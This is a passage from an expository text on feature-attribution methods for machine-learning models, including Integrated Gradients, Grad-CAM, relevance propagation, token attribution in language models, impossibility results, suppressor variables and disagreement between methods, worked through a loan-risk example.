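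Slopes also depend on units. The slope for income in dollars is a thousandth of the slope for income in thousands of dollars, so the ranking of features in a chart of raw slopes can depend on the units the lender used. A common remedy, gradient × input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value. This cancels the units but makes zero the reference, even if an income of zero is not a sensible comparison. For images, where slopes often jump between neighbouring pixels, SmoothGrad averages the slopes over many noisy copies of the image, and the user must choose how much noise to add.

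### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues developed Integrated Gradients to deal with flat regions. The method averages the slopes along a straight line from a reference x′ to the case x, then multiplies the average by how far the feature moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the case. In the lending example, a and b both equal α along the line. The slope for the missed payment is 20 + 30α, which rises from 20 to 50 and averages 35. The slope for the debt rises from 10 to 40 and averages 25. Each feature changes by 1, so the scores are 35 for the missed payment and 25 for the debt.

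The scores sum to 60. Completeness holds for any differentiable model because small changes along a path add up to the total change between its ends. The method also works for the applicant with five missed payments. As missed payments rise from zero to five, the slope is 10 for the first three-fifths of the line and 0 afterwards. The average slope is therefore 6, and 6 × 5 gives the full 30 points. In practice, the software averages the slopes at 20 to 300 positions along the line.

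All paths between the same two endpoints give the same total, but they may divide it differently between the features. Changing one feature completely before the other gives the earlier splits of 20 and 40 or 50 and 10, depending on which changes first. If both change together but the debt lags behind, with b = α², each feature gets 30. Shapley's rule averages the paths that change one feature at a time, while Integrated Gradients uses the diagonal path.

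The two approaches agree on the lending formula because its interaction is a plain product. They disagree on, for example, a loan limit set at the smaller of two amounts, one based on income and the other on savings. If the income amount is 1 thousand and the savings amount is 3 thousand, with zero as the reference for both, the income amount is smaller all along the diagonal, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole limit of 1 thousand. Shapley's rule gives each amount half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

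They justified the straight line by arguing that no other single path always gives equal scores to features with equal roles and equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves that four other sets of axioms do single out the method within a class of alternatives.

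The user still has to choose the reference. If it is a black image, a black pixel in the input matches the reference and must score 0, even if the model recognises an object by its dark outline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general form of the method that averages over a population of references. For the loan applicant, this gives scores of 32.5 and 12.5, the same as the interventional Shapley values. The line from the reference to the input also passes through inputs that cannot occur, such as an applicant with half a missed payment, and the model's slopes there count as much as any others.

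### Heatmaps for images

Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap from the inner layers of a convolutional network, a common type of image model. Such a network runs small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers for how strongly some pattern, such as fur or a wheel, appears at each place. The last grids may have only 7 by 7 cells. To explain the output for "pneumonia", the software takes these steps:

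1. For each feature map Aᵏ, compute the slope of the pneumonia output with respect to every cell, and average the slopes to get a weight αₖ.
2. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
3. Set negative totals to zero, and stretch the grid to the size of the picture.

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The result shows roughly where the patterns that favour pneumonia are, but its values do not sum to the prediction. The last step removes evidence against pneumonia. The stretching also makes the heatmap look more precise than it is, since each of the 7 columns covers 32 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. Averaging the slopes can also hide evidence. If a pattern raises the output in one corner and lowers it equally in another, its weight is 0 and the heatmap highlights neither corner. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying slopes and maps cell by cell.

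Layer-wise relevance propagation scores individual pixels. It passes the output back through the network, dividing it at each unit in proportion to what the unit's inputs contributed. If a unit received 3 from one input and 1 from another, the method splits a score of 8 at that unit into 6 for the first input and 2 for the second. The pixel scores sum to the output, apart from whatever the network's bias terms absorb.

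Proportions don't determine how to divide a product such as 30ab, so the method needs a separate rule for multiplication. One rule splits the 30 points equally, so the applicant's features a and b get 35 and 25, and the constant keeps 10. Another rule treats a as fixed and gives all 30 points to b, so a gets 20 and b gets 40.

Sundararajan and colleagues object more basically that the scores can differ between two networks that make identical predictions. The lender could replace 30ab with 30 × max(0, a + b − 1) without changing the risk for any possible applicant. But the new unit receives 1 from a, 1 from b and −1 from the constant, so dividing its 30 points in proportion to these inputs gives them 30, 30 and −30 points. The missed payment now scores 50 and the debt 40, while Integrated Gradients still gives 35 and 25.

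### Scoring words and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Each token enters the network as a long list of numbers, so a backward pass yields a slope for every number on the list. The software must combine these slopes into one score per token, either by measuring their overall size or by multiplying each slope by its corresponding number and adding the products.

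In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested how well such scores find the word that matters. They used about 29,000 examples in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. For the small Llama-3.2-1B model, the size of the slopes succeeded in 28 per cent of cases and gradient × input in 37 per cent, against 24 per cent for random scores. AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation that splits products equally, succeeded in 88 per cent.

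The ranking changed with the model. On the smallest GPT-2 model, AttnLRP reached 71 per cent and another method, ALTI-Logit, reached 87 per cent. On the smaller of two BERT models, plain slopes did as well as AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain the differences. They also had to assume that a model that picks the right verb form does so by using the verb's subject, which is likely but not certain.

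Scores also depend on which output they explain. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined a prediction about a person's politics. The word "Columbia" had the most influence on the output for "liberal", and "the South" had the most on the output for "conservative". Their method can also score each token's influence on the model's confidence or on its probabilities for all possible next words at once. In tests that removed tokens, these two versions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The scores measure only the size of a word's influence, so they don't show whether the word raised or lowered the output.

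A slope at one point also doesn't show how features change each other's effects. In the lending formula, high debt raises the slope for a missed payment from 20 to 50. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha (2026) combine such second-order effects with the information lost from masking a token to compute token scores. They report higher faithfulness and closer agreement with human annotations than existing methods.

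Developers can also remove text and see how the output changes, as in LIME, but they must decide how much text counts as one feature. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, computed Shapley values for six models that answer questions about videos, treating each frame and each word as a feature. They blacked out frames and replaced words with blank space. A single frame usually contributed less than a single word. But for one model that received up to 180 frames, the video as a whole contributed strongly because many small scores added up. Whether the model appears to rely mainly on text therefore depends partly on whether one compares single features or totals.

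### Explaining a long answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a word in the prompt can affect the answer through this intermediate text. Suppose a prompt states that Ben is 10 and Ann is three years older, and the model writes "Ann is 13" and then "so she is a teenager". The last phrase may depend directly on "13" and hardly at all directly on the prompt. Adding up only the prompt's direct influences would miss that the 13 came from the prompt.

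Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace such chains. Their method, CAGE, scores every earlier token's influence on each new one, sets negative influences to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then multiplies these shares along each path back to the prompt. If "teenager" draws 80 per cent of its influence from "13", and "13" draws half of its influence from "Ben is 10", that phrase gets 40 per cent by this path. Across four Llama and Qwen models, CAGE improved on the direct sums by up to 40 per cent on average and 134 per cent at most. Because CAGE sets negative influences to zero, it doesn't show which words count against an answer.

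*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the negative scores. It runs the model twice on one fixed response, first with the original prompt and then with the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-text marker. It then divides the change in the response's log-probability among those tokens. At each step inside the network, it uses the actual change between the two runs instead of the slope at one point, and when two factors change together, it splits their joint effect equally. For the lending formula, this rule gives 35 and 25.

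Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 13 tasks with the model Qwen3-8B. In one test, they masked the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how quickly the response became less probable. DeltaTrace did best on 10 tasks. When a task required finding two facts planted in a long text, the tenth of tokens it scored highest contained 67 per cent of the planted evidence, against 47 per cent for the next best method.

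The two kinds of test did not always agree. On that task and two similar ones, masking the top tokens from another method, FlashTrace, made the response improbable sooner than masking DeltaTrace's, although DeltaTrace had found more of the evidence. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace as following influence back through the generated text for a limited number of steps. The tests may disagree because a response depends on other words besides the planted sentences, including the wording of the question.

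### Why attention weights are not importance scores

Most language models are transformers, which contain many components called attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 across the tokens it has access to, then uses them to take a weighted sum of the information those tokens carry. The model already computes these weights, so shading the words by weight is easy, but the result may not explain the prediction.

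But a head multiplies the value at each position by its attention weight, so the weight alone doesn't show how much that position contributes. A weight of 0.9 on a value of 0 contributes nothing, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 50 contributes 5. Weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word counts against the output. After the first layer, each position also holds information from other tokens, and later layers may not use the head's output. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which very different attention weights led to nearly the same predictions.

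*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) compares attention weights with the effect of removing text. For the model Phi-3.5-mini, the weights averaged over all heads were a poor guide to this effect. When the model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, the average weight was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token, although one head had concentrated on the three distances in the text.

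Cohen-Wang and colleagues then learned how much to rely on each attention head. They removed random parts of the text 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and fitted one coefficient per head to predict the effects of the removals. The resulting scores were about as accurate as those from a LIME-style surrogate fitted separately to each response, which needs at least 32 runs of the model. Scoring a new response took less than half the time of one run. Attention weights can therefore help estimate importance, but only after someone has measured which heads matter.

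### All the scores for one applicant

The table lists the loan applicant's scores, including those for the two decision trees explained earlier with TreeSHAP. Complete scores sum to 60 when the reference is an applicant with neither problem, and to 45 when it is the population. The missed payment ranks first in every row, but the debt's score ranges from 2.5 to 40.

| Method | Reference | Missed payment | High debt | Sum |
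|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, single-reference | Neither problem | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Shapley, interventional | Population | 32.5 | 12.5 | 45 |
| Shapley, conditional | Population | 37.5 | 7.5 | 45 |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent, missed payment at the top | Population | 42.5 | 2.5 | 45 |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent, debt at the top | Population | 27.5 | 17.5 | 45 |
| LIME, σ about 1.2 | Neither problem | 40 | 30 | 70 |
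| Occlusion | Neither problem | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Gradient | None | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Integrated Gradients, straight line | Neither problem | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Relevance propagation, product split equally | None (constant keeps 10) | 35 | 25 | 60 |

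## What may one conclude about the model from a score?

Even if the loan officer accepts the developer's choice of method and reference, two readings of the bars that seem safe are wrong. A positive score does not imply that raising the feature would raise the prediction, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature doesn't matter. A model with a single feature is enough to refute both readings.

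### A model with one feature

Suppose a feature x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and a model returns x². The average output over this population is 1/3. With the population as the reference, any complete method must give x a score of x² − 1/3, the whole difference between the prediction and the average, because x is the only feature.

| x | Output | Score | Output if x rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
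| −0.9 | 0.81 | +0.48 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.577 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | +0.48 | 1.00 |

At x = 0.577 the score is 0, although the output is rising with a slope of 1.15. The score is +0.48 at both x = −0.9 and x = 0.9, but raising x lowers the output at the first point and raises it at the second. Because the curve is symmetric, every pair of opposite values has equal scores and opposite slopes. The sign of the score therefore matches the direction of change for exactly half the population, which is no better than chance.

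The score of +0.48 is correct, since the output for this case is 0.48 above the average. It compares the case with the rest of the population and doesn't describe how the output would change if x changed slightly.

Researchers have relied on the mistaken reading in published work. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues computed Shapley values for the eligibility rules of cancer trials. Liu's team concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, the trial's measure of how much a treatment improves survival, but a value near zero does not establish that a rule has no effect.

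### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result about methods that are complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. They expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but have not proved one.

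They treat the person reading the scores as somebody carrying out a hypothesis test:

1. Fix a case, a feature and a distance δ. The question is how the output behaves when the feature moves by up to δ in either direction and the other features stay the same.
2. Write down two rival answers, g₀ and g₁. For example, under g₀ the output rises with the feature, and under g₁ it falls.
3. Let the user see the scores and choose between g₀ and g₁ by any rule at all, including one that involves chance.
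4. Judge the rule by its worst results. Its specificity is the lowest probability of choosing g₀ among all the models for which g₀ is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of choosing g₁ among all those for which g₁ is true.

The theorem is that, for any complete and linear method and any rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the scores and guesses g₁ 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. This already reaches this limit, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

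The proof assumes that the feature can take a range of values around the case, and that the reference includes some values more than δ away from it. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that follow g₀ or g₁ near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, because a common type computes piecewise linear functions.

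Three small models show how the proof works. The feature's values are again evenly distributed between −1 and 1, and the case to explain is x = 0.5.

| Model | Output for x below 0 | Output for x from 0 up | Average output | Score at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | x | x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Flat | 0.5 + 2x | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Falling | 1 + 3x | 1 − x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

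All three models predict 0.5 for this case, and the feature has a score of 0.5 in each. A user who sees only the score must therefore treat them alike. If the user's rule picks "falling" with probability p, it is right about the falling model with probability p and wrong about the rising one with the same probability. The rule's sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum is at most 1.

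The same construction shows in general that any score is compatible with any local behaviour. We can keep any behaviour near the case and tilt the line further out until the average output gives the score we want. The assumption about the reference ensures that tilting the line changes the average, and the assumption about the model class ensures that the result is a possible model. With many features, linearity lets us do this for one feature at a time.

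The theorem rules out inferring the model's behaviour near the case from the scores of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Some later accounts of it are wrong. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both properties.

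The result is also about the worst case. A user might face only well-behaved models and do much better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues give one reason to doubt this, using curves of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable reference, the score at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope for more than a quarter of these curves. Because models aren't trained by drawing coefficients at random, they also ran experiments on real data.

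### Tests on trained networks

They used eight datasets. Five were tables, covering wine origins, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins in *E. coli* bacteria and the age of abalone. The other three were image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and drew 20 test cases.

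They then asked two questions about individual features. The recourse question was whether the output is higher on average when the feature goes up than when it goes down, which an applicant would need to know to change a decision. The spurious-feature question was whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, as it would be if a network relied on a watermark in an X-ray. To find the true answers, they moved the feature by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 altered copies of the input.

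Bilodeau and colleagues compared these answers with what a user would infer from the scores. For recourse, the user predicts that the output rises with the feature if its score is above some threshold. For spurious features, the user looks only at the size of the score. The researchers plotted the share of correct alarms against the share of false alarms at 40 thresholds to get an ROC curve, on which guessing gives a diagonal line.

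SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which use the model's behaviour near the case, did much better on some of the tabular tasks but failed on others. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were simple enough for a local slope to be a good guide. On images, every method was close to guessing.

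Part of the failure on recourse probably comes from reading only the sign of each score. Even in a linear model, a feature below its average gets a score with the opposite sign to its coefficient, so the sign gives the wrong direction. This would also help explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with every feature's minimum as the reference than with zeros, which stood for the averages in the tabular data. No value can be below the minimum, so the sign never flips. The image results are limited because the tests concerned ten single pixels per picture, whereas people read heatmaps by region.

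### What the theorem leaves standing

If a model is linear, a user who knows the reference can work out a feature's coefficient from its score. In the simplified lending model, dividing the score of −4 for an applicant with no missed payment by the difference from the average, −0.2, gives the coefficient of 20. A user who sees only the bar chart can't do this calculation, because the chart usually omits the averages.

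The gradient is also reliable for very small changes. In the x² model it is 1.15 at x = 0.577 and −1.8 at x = −0.9, the right direction both times. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any differentiable model there is some distance within which a test based on the gradient makes no errors. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even at that distance, because they also depend on outputs far from the case. But the user doesn't know how small the distance is.

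*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows how little one can learn about a function from its slope at one point. The paper starts with every function that would give the observed prediction, then keeps only those that would also give the observed explanation. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, meaning less able to fit random noise. By this definition, a gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP scores are not informative if it could be any decision tree.

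Both become informative once the user also knows, for example, that the tree is shallow or that the model's slopes and curvature are small. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose such facts, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood and not just at one point. Otherwise, they find it hard to imagine current local explanations satisfying Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

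The most dependable option is to test the model directly. An officer who wants to know whether the missed payment matters can change that entry and run the model again. For a feature with many values, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs a random search needs if the output cannot change faster than a known rate. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5 per cent can move the output by 1 per cent. By their formula, five runs would detect such an effect 92 per cent of the time for a single feature, and about 20,000 runs would detect it more than 90 per cent of the time for ten features changing together. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Neither search ever finds an effect that does not exist.

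Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, try to repair the scores themselves by replacing the distant reference with small random changes around the case. They credit each feature with the amount by which holding it fixed reduces the variance of the output. In the x² model, with changes of standard deviation 0.1, the size of the score is about 0.033 at x = −0.9 and 0.014 at x = 0.577, where it was previously a misleading zero. But x = 0.9 gets the same score as x = −0.9, because variance does not show whether increasing x raises or lowers the output. The user must also choose how large the random changes are.

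A score of 0 is better evidence if it holds for many cases, but even then the model may depend on the feature. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model of two features whose joint values lie on a ring. The output varies with both features, yet one of them has an interventional score of 0 at every point on the ring. The interventional value function fills in unknown features using combinations off the ring, which never occur in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could therefore choose the model's outputs for those combinations to make the score 0.

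They also prove that the model can do without a feature if the feature's score is 0 for every combination of the features' individual values, including combinations that never occur together. In practice, the developer shuffles each column of the data independently, computes KernelSHAP scores on the shuffled cases and averages their absolute values for each feature. A small average justifies dropping the feature. This conclusion is about the model as a whole and requires many scores, whereas the officer has only one.

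### Can an irrelevant feature outrank a relevant one?

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have objected to SHAP on logical grounds since 2023. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, and irrelevant if it belongs to no such set. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough.

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva give a model with two features, p and q, each either 0 or 1:

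| p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain has p = 1 and q = 1. The output is 1 whenever p = 1, so p is relevant and q is not. With all four rows equally common, the average output is 0.75. Knowing only that p = 1 raises the average to 1, and knowing only that q = 1 raises it to 1.25. Feature p therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, which averages to a score of 0. Feature q adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.25, so the entire total goes to the irrelevant feature.

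The problem also occurs in other models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes-or-no features from four upwards, there is a model and a case in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. Létoffé and colleagues describe further examples with continuous features and outputs that never jump, so smoothness does not prevent the problem. They conclude that researchers ought to reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP.

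The standard reply is that these results concern one value function, and the critics agree. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to that choice. Under the usual value function, learning that p is 1 raises the expected output in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so the average is correctly 0. That score is a poor guide to which feature settles the prediction, because SHAP does not measure that.

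Létoffé and colleagues replace the value function with one that is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Shapley's formula then gives p a score of 1 and q a score of 0, as they want. But the new scores don't show how much a feature changes the prediction, which a loan officer may need to know. For the applicant with a predicted risk of 70, only the missed payment and the high debt together guarantee that figure, so each scores 0.5. They would still score 0.5 each if removing the debt lowered the risk to 69 instead of 30, unless the developer decided that a one-point change was too small to count.

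The earlier dispute about impossible cases also applies here. Létoffé and colleagues allow a version that checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases. Everyone in the lender's population with a missed payment has a predicted risk of 70, so under this version the missed payment alone guarantees the prediction and scores 1, while the debt scores 0. Whether the debt is relevant therefore depends on whether a borrower with a missed payment and no debt counts as possible.

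Létoffé and colleagues compared how the two kinds of score rank the top five features on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset about iris flowers and around 0.7 on another small one, but 0 on handwritten digits, so their summary that there is essentially no correlation is too strong. The comparison can't show which ranking is better, since the two value functions measure different things.

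### Features that matter only as corrections

Users often want to use a score to learn about the world as well as the model, for instance which patients have a disease and why. A score can mislead them about the world even if it describes the model perfectly.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Suppose that normal blood pressure is 90 plus half a person's age, and that the disease raises it by 20. Half the people of every age are ill, so age alone is useless for diagnosis. The best model subtracts the normal pressure from the measured one:

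output = pressure − 90 − 0.5 × age

This gives 20 for everyone who is ill and 0 for everyone who is healthy. The average age is 50, the average pressure is 125 and the average output is 10. For a linear model like this one, interventional SHAP gives these scores:

| Patient | Pressure | Output | Score of pressure | Score of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, ill | 145 | 20 | +20 | −10 |
| Aged 70, healthy | 125 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
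| Aged 30, ill | 125 | 20 | 0 | +10 |
| Aged 30, healthy | 105 | 0 | −20 | +10 |

The model is perfect, but only because it uses age. A reading of 125 is normal at 70 and high at 30, so the reading alone cannot distinguish the two patients. For the 30-year-old, who is ill, the explanation assigns all the importance to age. A doctor could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model treats youth as a risk factor, and might reject the model as absurd.

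Statisticians call a feature like age a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the outcome, but it removes irrelevant variation from a feature that is related to it. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting and weather as possible suppressors in photographs. Similarly, if a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, one cannot tell from the score whether the model is exploiting a link between sex and job performance or removing the influence of sex from some other measurement.

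Changing the method rarely helps. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the scores in a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. Interventional SHAP, conditional SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. In some versions of the problem, the suppressor's weight was more than twice that of the informative feature. Conditional SHAP gives age a nonzero score even though knowing only a patient's age doesn't change the expected output. Age does change it once the pressure is known, and the score averages the effect of learning age first and the effect of learning it second.

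The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all used the relationship between each feature and the outcome or the model's output across the data. One of them takes the covariance of each feature with the model's output, which is 0 for age in the example above.

Haufe and colleagues regard a non-zero score for a suppressor as a failure. They think a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, because people who want to check a model or discover something new will assume that it is. This requirement is reasonable for a scientist looking for signs of disease, but wrong for an engineer deciding which inputs the program needs, since deleting age would ruin the predictions. The scores in the table are faithful to the model, so the engineer can use them, but they don't show a doctor which features are associated with the disease.

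Testing each feature's association with the outcome separately can miss interactions between features. Suppose a machine fails exactly when two switches are in the same position, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down regardless of the other's position. Neither switch alone helps predict failure, though together they determine it. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) accept this limitation and look for a method that handles both interactions and suppressors.

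Their main example is a blood glucose test for diabetes, taken by patients who have eaten breakfast against the doctor's orders. Of these patients, 15 per cent have diabetes. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation. Suppose two patients have a reading of 130. For the one who ate 20 grams of carbohydrate, a healthy reading would have been about 93, so the probability of diabetes is over 99 per cent. For the one who ate 110 grams, a healthy reading would have been about 129, so the probability is well under 1 per cent. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score.

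That is sound as a prediction, because the breakfast explains the high reading and diabetes is no longer needed to explain it. It doesn't mean that eating more protects against diabetes. Glucose here is a collider, a common effect of two causes. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated until someone learns the glucose level, and then evidence for one becomes evidence against the other.

Martin and Haufe remove this link by calculating what would happen if somebody set the glucose level directly instead of observing it. A glucose level set this way gives no information about its usual causes, so the breakfast gets a score of zero. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what. Here the diagram comes from medical knowledge, and in general it cannot be derived from observational data alone, however much there is.

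### Why a score is not a causal effect

The same limit applies to any score that software computes from a model and its data. In the earlier lender example, the model is risk = 10 + 20a. One borrower in five has missed a payment. Of these, 30 per cent default, compared with 10 per cent of the others, and the missed payment scores 16.

These records could have come from either of two different towns. In Ashby, a missed payment triggers penalty charges that push some borrowers into default. If the lender helped borrowers catch up before the charges began, their risk of default would fall to 10 per cent. In Barton, job losses cause both the missed payments and the defaults, so helping borrowers catch up on one payment would leave their risk at 30 per cent.

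The records are the same in both towns, so the lender gets the same model, the same reference population and the same score of 16. The effect of helping is 20 points in Ashby and zero in Barton, so nobody can work out the effect from the score. A more accurate model or a better attribution method would not change this, because the records would still be identical.

Despite its name, interventional SHAP also changes only an input to the program, and that change lowers the predicted risk equally in both towns.

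A feature can have weight in a model because it causes the outcome, results from it, shares a cause with it, or corrects another feature. Only in the first case would changing the feature change the outcome. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a medical condition that causes a symptom. A drug that suppresses the symptom would change the model's output but not the condition.

A score of zero does not show that a feature has no effect on the outcome. Suppose a training course raises people's incomes, and higher incomes prevent defaults. A model that already includes income may not use the course, because the course affects defaults only through income. The course would then score zero even though it prevents defaults.

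This matters most when an explanation becomes advice. A bank can rerun its model to find which changes would turn a refusal into an approval, but those results describe the bank's decision, not whether the borrower would default. Haufe and colleagues warn that it would be irresponsible to treat such changes as ways of altering the outcome. They cite a proof by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues that reliable advice on what to change generally requires complete knowledge of how the data arose, which is rarely available. To learn whether catching up on payments makes borrowers less likely to default, the bank would have to offer help catching up to a random group of them and compare default rates, or defend its assumptions about why people default.

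## Do the methods agree, and how is their accuracy tested?

Data scientists who run two methods on the same prediction often get two different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84 per cent) had often found that the explanations disagreed in some way.

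Almost none of them minded if the numbers differed, because 24 of the 25 thought that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. They looked at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose one method ranks a missed payment (+), high debt (+) and income (−) as the top three features, and another ranks high debt (+), missed payment (+) and income (+):

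| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features on both lists | 3 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Top features in the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Top features with the same sign | 2 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same position and same sign | 0 of 3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

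By these measures, the methods in the earlier table for the loan applicant agree perfectly, because they all rank the missed payment first and give both features a positive score.

### How often the methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used the records of 4,937 criminal defendants from COMPAS, an American tool that scores the risk of reoffending, along with 1,000 German loan applications, a large set of news sentences and a set of photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. For the news sentences, most pairs ranked fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

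The highest and lowest agreement both occurred on the photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same large regions of each picture. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The measure of agreement also affects the result. The defendants' records have only seven features, so any two lists of the top five must share at least three.

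Sampling noise probably explains little of this, because the researchers added samples until the scores settled. On the defendants' data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. The simplified lending model, risk = 10 + 20a + 10b, shows how the groups can disagree even when all four methods are correct. For an applicant with high debt and no missed payment, plain gradients and SmoothGrad return the coefficients, 20 for the missed payment and 10 for the debt, so the missed payment ranks first. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero return 0 and 10, so the debt ranks first.

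In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same defendant and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7.0 per cent. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33 per cent), that its explanation matched their intuition (32 per cent), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent). Intuition is a poor basis for choosing an explanation if the aim is to find out whether a model has learned something odd.

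Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two measured faithfulness. The first two groups, 12 people in all, are the 86 per cent who the paper says chose arbitrarily or didn't know how to choose.

### Different questions

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods compute different things. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to differences in how the methods fill in absent features and treat interactions between features. A single method can also give different explanations under different settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, describes how the highlighted area in an occlusion heatmap moves when the user changes the size of the square that covers part of the image.

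Sarpong and Commey therefore advise against treating a disagreement as substantive until the user has ruled out the ordinary causes. The user should check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compare their value functions and references, then rerun each with more samples.

### Sampling noise

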